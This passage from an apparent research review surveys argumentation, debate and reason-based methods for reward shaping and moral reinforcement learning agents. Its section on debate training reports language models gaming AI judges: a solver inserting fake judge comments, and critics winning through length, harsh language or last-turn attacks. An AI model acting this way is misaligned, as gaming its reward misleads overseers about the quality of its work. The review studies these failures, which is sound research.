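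The football results fit this account. The advised learners did much better than the team that always followed the same advice, so they must have learned when to depart from it. But Gao and Toni did not test how quickly the takers would recover from deliberately false advice. They also cite only experimental evidence that learning with look-back advice converges whatever the potentials are. The proof that shaping preserves the best policy applies only to a single learner and to potentials that depend on the state alone.

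Teams of agents are a harder case. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove that shaping with state potentials has the same effect as changing a learner's initial estimates, so advice of this kind is a head start that experience can overwrite. They also prove that this shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the sets of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

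A game can have several equilibria, and advice can change which one the agents reach. Suppose two delivery robots often meet in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but keeping right is faster. If bad advice teaches both to keep left, either robot would cause a collision by switching alone, so the slower behavior can persist long after the bonus for following the advice has stopped mattering. Devlin and colleagues found that shaping changed both how quickly a team of takers learned and how well it finally performed. The team's final performance improved in the case they show, but they warn that misleading advice could make it worse.

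### Tests with deep learning

*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later tested the bonus with deep neural networks, using potential-based advice on two single-agent tasks and three team tasks in which agents rarely received rewards. On the team tasks, advised agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained with the original reward alone or with a leading method for spreading a reward over earlier steps. The advice came directly as potentials, without any arguments, so the study supports giving deep learners advice but did not test whether organising that advice as a graph helps.

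Two other projects combine arguments with neural networks for different purposes. *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022) applies arguments to preference labels. In 2026, Freedman and colleagues trained a claim checker using rewards from a graph, but without expert advice.

A direct test would give the same expert advice to the same deep learner as a graph, as a priority list and as plain sentences, and compare all three with learning without advice. The advice would need to include ties and deliberate mistakes, because a graph and a list with the same strict ranking would produce identical bonuses.

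## Whether argument structure makes preference labels go further

Gao and Toni's experts had to write and rank their advice before training began. Picking the better of two clips takes less skill, but training a reward model requires many such choices, and each takes a person's time. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, a small experiment from 2022, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni tried to learn more from each choice by treating the clips as arguments. Researchers have since found other ways to learn more from preference labels.

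### From clips to a policy

The agent had to find its way through a maze inside a square with sides of length 1, moving 0.02 at a time. The method has six steps:

1. An untrained agent produces 100 random trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and here each has 20 steps and a random starting point.
2. Each trajectory becomes an argument. Two trajectories attack each other if the agent's positions in them are ever more than 0.2 apart at the same step.
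3. A person watches videos of pairs that attack each other and picks the better trajectory in each pair.
4. A program computes the preferred extensions, ranks them using the person's choices, and uses the ranking to label pairs that the person never saw.
5. A reward model learns to predict all these labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
6. The agent learns a policy from the reward model's output by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network.

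Argumentation is supposed to help in the fourth step, but every attack in this graph is mutual, which makes the preferred semantics much simpler than usual. If an outside trajectory attacks a member of a set, that member attacks it back, so every conflict-free set defends itself and is admissible. A preferred extension is therefore a conflict-free set that cannot be enlarged without creating a conflict. In the maze, this is a group of trajectories that all stay within 0.2 of one another, where no other trajectory stays within 0.2 of every member.

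Suppose routes a and b take the delivery robot through the ward, while c and d go around it. The two routes in each pair run close together, so the preferred extensions are {a, b} and {c, d}. A nurse compares a with c and prefers c. The program ranks two extensions by counting the person's choices between their members, so {c, d} ranks above {a, b} by one choice to none. From that one choice, the program produces four labels, which mark c and d as each better than both a and b.

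Groups can overlap, because one trajectory may be close to two others that are far from each other. The program in effect gives each trajectory the rank of the best group it belongs to. Two trajectories that attack each other never share a group, so a complete ranking of the groups provides a label for every attacking pair. The maze had 4,115 attacking pairs out of a possible 4,950, so 100 human choices produced 4,115 labels.

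A hundred choices may leave some pairs of groups tied or never compared, and Ward and colleagues don't explain how the program ranks them. Majorities can also prefer group A to B, B to C, and C to A, as sometimes happens in elections, but sorting the groups assumes that such cycles can't occur.

Once the ranking is complete, the program removes the attacks from worse trajectories on better ones. It passes the resulting list of winners and losers directly to the reward model. The program never computes which arguments are accepted in the new graph, so no argument can be reinstated the way the hospital's ban was. A clustering program with the same distance threshold and the same rule for overlaps would produce the same labels.

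Most of these attacks probably reflect where the agent started, so it is also a stretch to call them disagreements about correct behaviour, as Ward and colleagues do. If the starting points covered the square evenly, about 89 per cent of pairs would start more than 0.2 apart, and so would attack each other whatever the agent did next. The actual share of attacking pairs was 83 per cent. Turning left may be correct in one corner of a maze and turning right in another, but in this graph the two runs attack each other.

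### Results from one maze

The table compares reward models trained with and without the spreading of labels. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons that the model predicted correctly. The last column gives the agent's average distance from the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 15 minutes of policy training.

| Source of the labels | Number of labels | Accuracy | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
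| 100 human choices | 100 | 0.798 | 0.969 |
| 100 human choices, spread | 4,115 | 0.847 | 0.689 |
| 200 human choices | 200 | 0.896 | 0.926 |
| 200 human choices, spread | 4,115 | 0.893 | 0.499 |
| True reward | 4,115 | 0.895 | 0.841 |
| True reward, spread | 4,115 | 0.954 | 0.746 |

Spreading 100 choices raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Collecting another 100 choices raised it by nearly ten, and with all 200, spreading no longer improved accuracy. The policies seemed to benefit from spreading with both 100 and 200 choices. With 100 unspread choices, the reward model overfitted and gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point, so the agent learned only to move down.

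Ward and colleagues point out that distance to the goal is an imperfect measure, because the way through a maze may first lead away from the exit. A policy trained directly on the true reward ended 0.646 from the goal, further than the policy trained on 200 spread choices. Either the learned reward was better than the true reward, which had taken about ten hours to design and tune, or distance is a poor measure of which policy was better.

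The last two rows are puzzling. Replacing labels based on the true reward with cruder ones based on groups should have lost information, yet accuracy rose by six points. The program already had a true-reward label for every attacking pair, so the group labels weren't filling in missing ones. It ranked the groups by their members' total reward, which lets a large group of mediocre runs outrank a small group of good ones. Perhaps the grouping smoothed out distinctions too fine for the model to learn. Or perhaps the test labels also came from the groups, which would make them easier to predict, but the paper doesn't specify their source.

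In another version, the researchers repeated all six steps in a cycle, so that each round began with the trajectories from the round before. Here spreading made the policy worse. It ended at a distance of 0.969, compared with 0.762 without spreading, even though its reward model had 773 labels instead of 131. The result surprised the researchers. One possible cause is that a trained agent's runs from the same starting point come to resemble one another, and pairs that stay within 0.2 never get a label, so the method cannot reward small improvements. (The paper is inconsistent about whether people supplied the labels in this version.)

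All of these results come from a single maze. The researchers trained the policy three times for each reward model, but they trained only one reward model per row, so the five-point gain in accuracy could be partly luck.

More importantly, people can't give this system reasons for their preferences. A person picks a clip but can't add, for example, that the agent in the other clip wasted time pushing against a wall. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether justifications help an agent learn, although the paper's title mentions reasoning about human preferences.

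A reason could have shown the program where to stop spreading a label to similar routes. Suppose a nurse rejects a route because it enters the ward. Another route stays in the corridor, a metre away, but the program treats it as similar and marks it down too. The reason "It went into the ward" would have prevented that mistake. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons along with choices.

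### Spreading labels without arguments

Newer methods generate extra labels from the reward model's own predictions. *LEASE* (2024) trains a reward model on a few human comparisons and uses it to label more pairs, but keeps only the labels with high confidence and low uncertainty. This selection affected the reward model's performance more than the extra data did. Ward and colleagues' method labels every attacking pair without filtering, however little evidence there is for the ranking.

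*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method finds the reward score that best separates the answers people preferred from those they rejected, then uses that score as a cut-off to label other answers as good or bad. Training relies on human labels at first and gradually shifts towards the machine-made ones. With 1 per cent of a large preference dataset, the method consistently beat strong alternatives that used 10 per cent.

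*PerSPL* (2026) spreads labels separately for each person, so that one user's choices don't overwrite another's. After each training round, it replaces all machine-made labels and restarts the reward model from scratch, but keeps the human labels fixed.

All of these methods work without an argument graph. Justifying the graph would require evidence that it spreads labels more accurately than a confidence filter does, and the maze experiment did not compare the two.

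### A debate over treatment

People can also give more labels if each one takes less effort. A doctor comparing two treatments for sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, may first have to look through dozens of measurements. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) trained two software agents to pick out a few measurements that support rival treatments. A judge decides which treatment has the better support, and the verdict becomes part of the reward.

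They used hospital records of 18,585 patients. Every four hours, a policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The patient's state consists of 44 features, such as heart rate, temperature and age. A baseline policy learns from a medical reward alone, mainly 15 points if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. A second policy also learns from debates:

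1. The new policy and the baseline policy each choose a treatment.
2. Two agents argue, one for each treatment. They take turns revealing a feature of the patient's state, up to three each.
3. The judge, a small neural network, sees only these six features and gives each treatment a score.
4. The new policy gains 5 points if its treatment scores higher and loses 5 if it scores lower. A tie earns nothing.

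If rᵉ is the medical reward and rᵈ is the result of the debate, the total reward at each step is

(1 − λ)rᵉ + λrᵈ

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the debates count. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward can change which policy is best. At λ = 0.25, the lowest setting above zero that the researchers tried, survival is worth 11.25 points and each debate won is worth 1.25. An average treatment has 13 steps, so a policy that wins every debate earns 16.25 points from them (leaving discounting aside), more than it gets for keeping the patient alive.

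This reduced the policies' medical performance. Sukovic and Radanovic consider the loss small, but they describe a trade-off that makes the choice of λ important. Even a policy trained only on debates remained competitive. They estimated performance from past records and did not use the policies to treat patients.

### How far to trust the judge

To train the judge, the researchers paired each treatment a clinician had prescribed with a random alternative and assumed the clinician's choice was better justified. No doctor judged these debates. With six randomly chosen features, the judge picked the clinician's treatment 65 per cent of the time. When a trained agent chose the six features, this rose to nearly 90 per cent. Features chosen by SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output, gave about 70 per cent.

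The figure of nearly 90 per cent partly measures how easily selected evidence sways the judge, because the agent argued for the clinician's treatment and had no opponent. A harder test added an adversary trained to make the judge choose the other treatment, with each side supplying three features. Agents that had learned by debating kept the judge's accuracy at about 85 per cent. With an agent that had learned to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy fell below chance, to 38 per cent.

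This is good reason to think that practice against an opponent produces evidence that is harder to overturn. A judge may also not need to see every feature. Policies trained on debates agreed with the clinicians about as often as policies whose judge saw all 44 features, though they fell further behind on medical performance as λ increased. If the same held for human judges, a doctor could label a pair of treatments after reading six measurements.

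But the evidence consists of facts about the patient, without reasons. A heart rate of 120 might count for or against giving more fluids, and the debate doesn't record which, because the judge's network makes that connection internally. There are no attacks between pieces of evidence and no semantics, so a reader would learn which six facts the judge saw but not why they favoured one treatment. Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that clear and expressive arguments are hard to find. They also note that real raters would disagree with one another more than their single set of assumed preferences allows.

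### Debate as a reward for language models

Language models can debate in sentences, so they can give reasons in their arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used such debates at Google DeepMind to train a model on mathematics problems. One copy of the model solves a problem and another criticises the solution. A weaker model, which is not trained, then votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

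Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. One trick was to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when the reward came from the true answers. The critic's gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters when the right answers are unknown, because nobody can then tell when to stop training.

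The same researchers tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit these comparisons even faster than verdicts on single solutions. Ward and colleagues' method and the sepsis debates both depend on pairwise choices, which is a reason to be careful with them when a model makes the choices.

Debate helps only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how accurately a weak model labelled a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems, but did not train anything on the labels. Adding a critic improved the labels in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

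Critics can also learn to win over the judge without finding real errors. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, even correct ones. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solver, then attacked in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues saw critics win almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

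A formal semantics would ignore length and harsh language, but the critic would still have the last turn. The critic could defeat a correct solution with a false objection that nobody gets to answer, unless someone checked the objection before it entered the graph.

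## Learning from stated reasons

People in the maze experiment could pick the better run but could not tell the program why it was better. Fifteen years earlier, Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007) had built a program that learns from such reasons. It learns rules for classifying cases, such as predicting which patients will survive an infection, and the rules must be consistent with an expert's explanations.

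### Explaining one case at a time

Experts often struggle to state the general rules of their field, but they can usually explain a single case. *Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, 2009) gives examples of questions they can answer, such as why an infection killed a patient whose temperature was normal, or why a bishop is bad in a particular chess position. The answers are arguments, like "It rained because the air pressure was low the day before." An expert who says this is explaining the rain on that day, and needn't believe that low pressure always brings rain.

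The method runs in a loop:

1. The program learns rules from past cases with known outcomes.
2. It picks out a case that its current rules fail to explain.
3. The expert explains that case.
4. The program learns again. This time, at least one rule that covers the case must include the expert's reasons among its conditions.

The program can add conditions it finds in the data, such as a westerly wind. The expert therefore supplies only part of a rule, and only for the difficult cases. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, defends this back-and-forth by arguing that experts can't provide all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results first.

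A rule that has to include an expert's reasons can look less accurate than a rule found without them, even when it is better. A program that tries thousands of candidate rules will find some that fit the past cases by luck, and requiring the expert's reasons leaves fewer candidates to try. Možina therefore corrects each rule's estimated accuracy for the number of candidates the program tried. The correction made the learned rules significantly more accurate even when the program used no arguments.

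The argument-based program, ABCN2, did better than CN2, the standard rule learner it extends, in every experiment in the dissertation. But each experiment took up an expert's time, so there were too few for a valid statistical test. Možina also gave the program random arguments, which did not reduce its accuracy, and concluded that the method cannot do worse than CN2. This conclusion is too strong, because an expert with a mistaken theory would bias many rules in the same direction, which random errors do not do.

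Rago and colleagues classify this method as informal argumentation. It has no attacks and no semantics. If two experts explained similar cases in conflicting ways, the program could satisfy both explanations by learning a rule for each.

### Coaching by counter-argument

In machine coaching, developed by the computer scientist Loizos Michael, the program makes a prediction and shows the argument behind it. If the human coach disagrees, they give a counter-argument, which the program adds directly as a new rule with priority over the one it attacks. ABCN2, by contrast, uses a person's arguments only to constrain its search for rules.

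Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, argue more generally that programs should store what they learn as arguments. Suppose a program has seen only white beans come out of a bag, so it forms the argument that any bean from the bag is white. It then learns that small beans from the bag are black. The newer argument is more specific, so it takes priority for small beans, and the program can keep the older one for the rest. If the program also learns that wrinkled beans are green, it cannot decide the colour of a bean that is both small and wrinkled. It can report both possible colours with the reason for each, and ask a person which argument should take priority.

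The main formal result for machine coaching is what learning theorists call a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. After a manageable number of exchanges, the program will, with high probability, agree with the coach about most new cases from the same source. Because the guarantee is only of agreement with the coach, the program can also learn the coach's mistakes. The guarantee no longer holds if the cases come from a different source, for example when a robot moves to another hospital.

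### Rules with priorities

ABCN2 and machine coaching both make predictions. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed an agent that acts on the reasons people give it, and Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested one. The agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. Two facts matter morally:

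- B: There is a person on the bridge, whom the agent may push into the water by walking into them.
- D: There is a person in the water, who will drown unless the agent pulls them out.

The agent reasons in a logic devised by the philosopher John Horty. A default rule X → Y makes fact X a reason for duty Y, but other reasons can override it. The bridge needs two rules:

δ₁: B → do not push
δ₂: D → rescue

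A default theory consists of background information, a set of default rules and an order of priority among them. A scenario is a set of rules that the agent might accept. A rule is binding in a scenario if it meets three conditions:

- The background information and the conclusions of the accepted rules establish its premise. Horty calls such a rule triggered.
- Those conclusions do not contradict its own conclusion.
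- No triggered rule with a higher priority contradicts it. If one does, it defeats the rule.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. The agent acts on a proper scenario. When both facts hold and a single action can respect both duties, the only proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₂}. When no single action can respect both, the agent adds "not both" to its background information. If neither rule has priority, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both proper, and the agent picks one at random. If δ₂ ranks higher, it defeats δ₁, and {δ₂} is the only proper scenario.

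The duty not to push is a constraint that removes dangerous moves, and the agent chooses the best remaining move for its delivery. The duty to rescue is a goal, so a separate rescue policy takes over until the person is out of the water. That policy picks one move in each state, and the two duties conflict when the constraint forbids that move.

### One correction, step by step

A moral judge watches the agent and responds only when it does something wrong. The feedback is a pair: the duty that the agent breached, and the fact that grounded the duty. An agent that starts without any rules could learn as follows:

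1. Someone falls into the water and the agent carries on with its delivery. The judge replies (rescue, D), and the agent adds δ₂.
2. On a later trip, with nobody in the water, the agent pushes someone off the bridge. The judge replies (do not push, B), and the agent adds δ₁.
3. Now one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The rescue policy wants to move down, which the constraint forbids. The agent happens to pick {δ₁} and moves left.
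4. The judge replies (rescue, D). The agent already has δ₂, so it only changes the order. It ranks δ₂ above every rule in the scenario it acted on, which here means above δ₁.
5. The next time this happens, {δ₂} is the only proper scenario, and the agent moves down.

If the agent had picked {δ₂} in the third step, the judge would have had nothing to correct, and the tie would have remained.

Baum and colleagues argue, plausibly, that telling someone what they did wrong, and why, comes naturally to people. Dargasz's experiments, however, used a rule-based program instead of a human judge. The program already contained δ₁, δ₂ and the priority of rescue, so the experiments tested whether an agent can copy two rules and their order from a consistent teacher. They did not test whether people can supply useful pairs, or whether the agent learns more from pairs than from labels or plain sentences.

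### The bridge experiments

The main test used a seven-by-seven grid, and the agent could not see how long a person in the water had left. Dargasz first trained three neural networks: one to deliver parcels, one to rescue people, and one to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. The agent then learned its reasons from the judge's feedback over 100 episodes, but it learned how to act on them from rewards that Dargasz had written by hand.

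In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every parcel. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out a rescue in all of them. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which it detected a conflict between its duties. The agent had therefore learned and followed the judge's priority.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained by multi-objective learning, which gives separate rewards for separate aims. A method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combines them into a single reward,

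delivery reward + w × moral reward,

and computes the smallest weight w at which the best policy always puts morality first. If every episode began in the same position, a weight of 0.53 was enough. Allowing for every possible position raised it to 3.56, because an agent one step away from delivering its parcel must still find it worthwhile to turn back. (The agent trained with 3.45, slightly below this minimum.)

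The combined-reward agent also delivered every parcel. It rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which anyone fell in, and it never pushed anyone. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait for them. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell, so it made fewer rescues.

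On these results, the combined-reward agent behaved better. Dargasz replies that it exploited quirks of one simulation, such as a fixed drowning time, and that the judge's priority could not depend on such details because the judge did not know them. This is a good objection to waiting at the spot where people always fall, but it is less convincing against letting someone step off the bridge first, which is often sensible outside the simulation too. A fairer comparison would train the combined-reward agent with varied drowning times. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method cannot handle that kind of randomness, and Dargasz leaves the comparison with other multi-objective methods to future research.

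The reason-based agent had an advantage on a larger map with three bridges and four moving people. It delivered every parcel and earned 568 rescue rewards over the 577 episodes in which someone fell in. All 40 of its pushes happened when its duties conflicted. Calculating the weight for the rival agent alone exceeded a two-hour limit.

### Moving the danger

Dargasz also trained both agents in one layout and tested them, without retraining, in two changed versions of it. In the first, people fell into the water at a different place. In the second, the person who permanently blocked one of the two bridges blocked the other one instead. The table gives totals over 1,000 episodes, and the rescue figures count only episodes in which someone ended up in the water.

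| Test | Reason-based agent | Combined-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original place of falling | 536 rescues in 537 episodes, 17 pushes | 877 rescues in 877 episodes, no pushes |
| New place of falling | 99 rescues in 396 episodes, no pushes | 61 rescues in 791 episodes, 7 pushes |
| Other bridge blocked | 1,000 deliveries, 438 pushes | 477 deliveries, 195 pushes |

Neither agent performed well after either change, but the reason-based agent was easier to repair. When people began falling in a different place, it needed only a new rescue network, which trained for 7,000 episodes. The combined-reward agent needed a new weight and had to be completely retrained for 30,000 episodes. Both agents then rescued people reliably again.

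Blocking a bridge revealed a more serious weakness. Although the duty not to push was unchanged, the agent pushed people 438 times without detecting any conflict. Its risk network had been trained only with someone on the left bridge, so it failed to detect the danger on the right one. Retraining that network stopped the pushes, but the delivery network still directed the agent to the right bridge, and only 586 of 1,000 parcels arrived. After the delivery network was retrained too, the agent delivered all 1,000 without pushing anyone. An agent can therefore apply a reason such as "there is a person on the bridge" in a new place only if it can tell which of its moves there would breach the duty.

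### Default rules and argument graphs

Default rules look much like arguments. In the bridge dilemma, each triggered rule can become an argument, the conflict becomes a mutual attack, and the priority decides which attack succeeds. This produces two preferred extensions without a priority and one with it, which matches the result from the default rules. But the two approaches can disagree once there are three rules.

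Suppose the delivery robot has three duties, from lowest to highest priority:

- a: Stay out of the ward, because the patients are infectious.
- b: Take medicine into the ward, because a patient needs it.
- c: Take a blood sample to the laboratory at once, because it is about to spoil.

The robot cannot do both b and c now, but it can do c while obeying a. The argument graph is the familiar chain c → b → a. Duty c is accepted, b is rejected, and a is reinstated, so the robot goes to the laboratory and stays out of the ward.

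In the version of Horty's logic that Baum and colleagues use, a triggered rule can defeat a lower rule even if a higher rule has defeated the triggered rule itself. So b continues to defeat a, and the only proper scenario is {c}. The robot still goes to the laboratory, but it no longer has a duty to avoid the ward and may take a short cut through it. A designer who treated the two approaches as the same would lose reinstatement, the effect that restored the hospital's ban once the emergency was over.

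Translating from Horty's logic to an argument graph can also lose information. If the robot's battery will last for any two of three deliveries, Horty's logic can state "not all three", which gives three proper scenarios with two deliveries each. A graph with one node per delivery can't represent this limit, because an attack links two conflicting nodes and no two deliveries conflict. The designer would have to add arguments that combine deliveries.

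The feedback pairs also allow only some kinds of argument. A judge can change the ranking by linking a fact to a duty, but cannot dispute a fact. The doctor disputed one by reporting that the emergency was over.

A ranking also leaves out how strong each reason is. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that philosophers almost universally agree that reasons favour actions to different degrees. Under a fixed order, the higher duty wins however little it matters in the case at hand, and several weaker reasons can never add up to outweigh it. The agent ranks every duty absolutely above its delivery. In one of Dargasz's tests, the person in the water could not climb out but was in no danger of drowning. The agent still took the shortest route to them, although a slightly longer one would have let it deliver the parcel on the way.

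### Judges, facts and probabilities

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may contradict themselves, and leave the problem to future work. But their update rule can go wrong even with a consistent judge. Suppose, for example, that the judge ranks not pushing above rescuing, and the agent knows only δ₁. The agent ignores a drowning person while someone else is on a bridge far away, so the two duties do not conflict. The judge replies (rescue, D). The agent adds δ₂ and ranks it above δ₁, only because δ₁ was in the scenario it acted on. When a real conflict arises, the agent pushes someone, the judge objects, and the agent also ranks δ₁ above δ₂. Each rule now defeats the other, so neither {δ₁} nor {δ₂} is proper, and the agent accepts neither duty when the two conflict. Changing the order only when the rules conflict would avoid this.

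Someone also has to decide who may act as judge. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and giving the agent a few widely accepted reasons at the start. That would help with careless feedback, but not with stakeholders who hold different norms even after careful thought.

The agent also depends on facts the designer labelled in advance. It gets the values of B and D from the simulation. Baum and colleagues also assume that the agent can already identify, in every state, which actions would fulfil each duty. Dargasz uses neural networks for this, but she had to know the duties beforehand to train them. If a judge objected that the bridge was icy, the agent would have no label for ice and no network for crossing an icy bridge safely.

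Even with the right labels, a network can carry out a duty differently from how the judge understands it. The judge in the experiments expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge also wanted the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the agent went to the nearest person. The judge therefore kept correcting the agent about rules it already had, and this feedback could not change how the networks carried them out.

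The designers' most serious objection is that the agent ignores probabilities. Dargasz tested this by starting every episode in the dilemma, with a 50 per cent chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When a person in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone in 456. At 30 per cent, it arrived in time in only 413 and pushed someone in 450. Dargasz counts it as an advantage that the agent rushed in every time, since a trivial change in the odds, such as from 10 to 11 per cent, cannot reverse its priorities. But she accepts that a large change might be a good reason to reconsider them.

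A rough calculation shows how much the agent overlooks. At 10 per cent, waiting one step would lose about a tenth of the successful rescues, or 76. If the bridge cleared in that time, waiting would also prevent all 456 pushes. At 30 per cent, on the same assumption, waiting would lose about 124 rescues and prevent 450 pushes. Being pushed is not the same as drowning, so these numbers alone don't determine what the agent should do, but they are relevant to a good judgement.

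Dargasz proposes using another version of Horty's logic, in which rules can set the priorities of other rules. One rule would rank not pushing above rescue if some safe move still left a good enough chance of rescue, and another would rank rescue above not pushing if none did. Somebody has to choose what chance is good enough, but that threshold would be part of the agent's stated reasons instead of hidden in a reward.

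She also suggests splitting the duty to rescue in two, so that saving people before they drown ranks highest, followed by not pushing anyone, and then by getting people out as quickly as possible. The agent would rush only when there was no time to wait. To do so, it would need to estimate how long the person could stay afloat, which the agent in her experiments could not observe.

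## Settling conflicts between the norms of several stakeholders

Dargasz's agent learned its duties from a single judge, but a hospital's delivery robot is subject to norms from an infection-control team, ward staff, a manufacturer and the law, and these norms may conflict. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) proposed representing each stakeholder inside the machine with an avatar. When a decision is morally sensitive, the avatars supply arguments and the machine looks for an agreement among them.

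### The smart home

In their example, a family's smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system have each supplied norms in advance, and each norm promotes one or more values. From these norms and its sensor readings, the house builds five arguments:

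- A, from the parents: Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, the house should tell parents about bad behaviour, and once they know, it should not call the police. (Health, responsibility, autonomy)
- B, from the law: Smoking marijuana is illegal for a minor, and the house should report illegal behaviour to the police. (Health, legality)
- C, from the manufacturer: The house should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it. (Good to customers, privacy)
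- D, from the child: Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour.
- E, from the sensors: The smoking is recreational.

B conflicts with both A and C over whether to call the police. D undercuts B, and E undermines D. Nothing attacks E, so the child's defence fails. The law still conflicts with the parents and the manufacturer. The grounded extension is {E}, which does not settle whether the house should call the police. The two preferred extensions are {B, E} and {A, C, E}.

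To choose between them, the house compares the values that each extension promotes. The example ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers and health. Liao and colleagues (2019) give two ways of comparing sets of values. With this ranking, the "democratic" principle amounts to comparing each extension's highest value, and the "elitist" principle to comparing the lowest. {B, E} wins under the democratic principle because it promotes legality, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle the two extensions tie because the lowest value of both is health.

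The outcome depends on the ranking and on a technical choice that few families would know about. If responsibility ranked above legality, the police would not be involved under the democratic principle. Calling the result an agreement is also a stretch, since the parents and the manufacturer still object. The researchers expect certification authorities to supply the ranking, though users might set it for devices that cannot do much harm. They leave open how to decide the ranking and suggest that this may need another layer of argument.

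### Priorities as a last resort

A later version relies less on rankings. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, reject majority voting, and they also reject always putting the law first. A company could build a device that reports every offence, they point out, but who would buy it? If every stakeholder's norms recommend the same action, such as sounding the alarm when there is smoke in a hospital, the advisor simply recommends it. Otherwise it tries three methods in order:

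1. It works out how the stakeholders' arguments bear on one another, which may already settle the matter.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms, in case their joint expertise settles it.
3. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in this kind of situation.

The second method can resolve a dispute without overruling anyone. Suppose infection control permits robots to enter the ward in an emergency, and the ward staff have a norm that a flashing light counts as an emergency. Neither norm alone lets robots in when the light flashes, but together they do. A vote would not produce this result, because each stakeholder would vote based on its own norms.

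The advisor needs advance information about which situations are sensitive and what each stakeholder thinks about them. Someone can amend the norms later, but only offline. The advisor may also find several equally justified recommendations.

Alcaraz adds three objections that matter for a robot that learns. The robot has to wait for Jiminy to reason before it can act. Jiminy judges actions beforehand and does not learn from their results, so it may approve an action that makes a worse violation unavoidable later. And because the avatars stay inside the device, anyone who gains access to it can read or alter a stakeholder's reasoning.

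### Counting violations during learning

The normative supervisor, developed by Neufeld and colleagues, checks an agent's actions against one set of norms. It writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule. A strict rule (→) always holds, a defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something overrides it, and a defeater (⤳) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. The ward's norms might look like this:

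⇒ do not enter
emergency ⤳ enter
flashing light → emergency

When the light is flashing, a theorem prover can no longer derive that entering is forbidden. The prover's running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

The supervisor originally worked as a filter that removed forbidden actions before each move. If every action was forbidden, it left those that broke the norms least. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) also used it during training. Each time the agent acts, the supervisor gives a separate score of −1 if it can prove the action was forbidden, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns separate estimates of future task reward and future violations. It can then add the two with a suitable weight, or minimise violations first and use reward to choose among the remaining actions.

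Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as most compliant. A penalty ten times larger multiplies every policy's total penalty by ten, so their ranking stays the same. But a designer who adds the two estimates must choose a weight that suits the penalty.

The test was a small version of the video game Pac-Man, with one ghost. Eating the ghost while it is blue earns 200 points, but the norms forbid it indirectly: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more. The two methods, adding the estimates and ranking them, gave identical results, so the table shows them together.

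| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary learning, then filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Violations counted in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Violations counted in training, then filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

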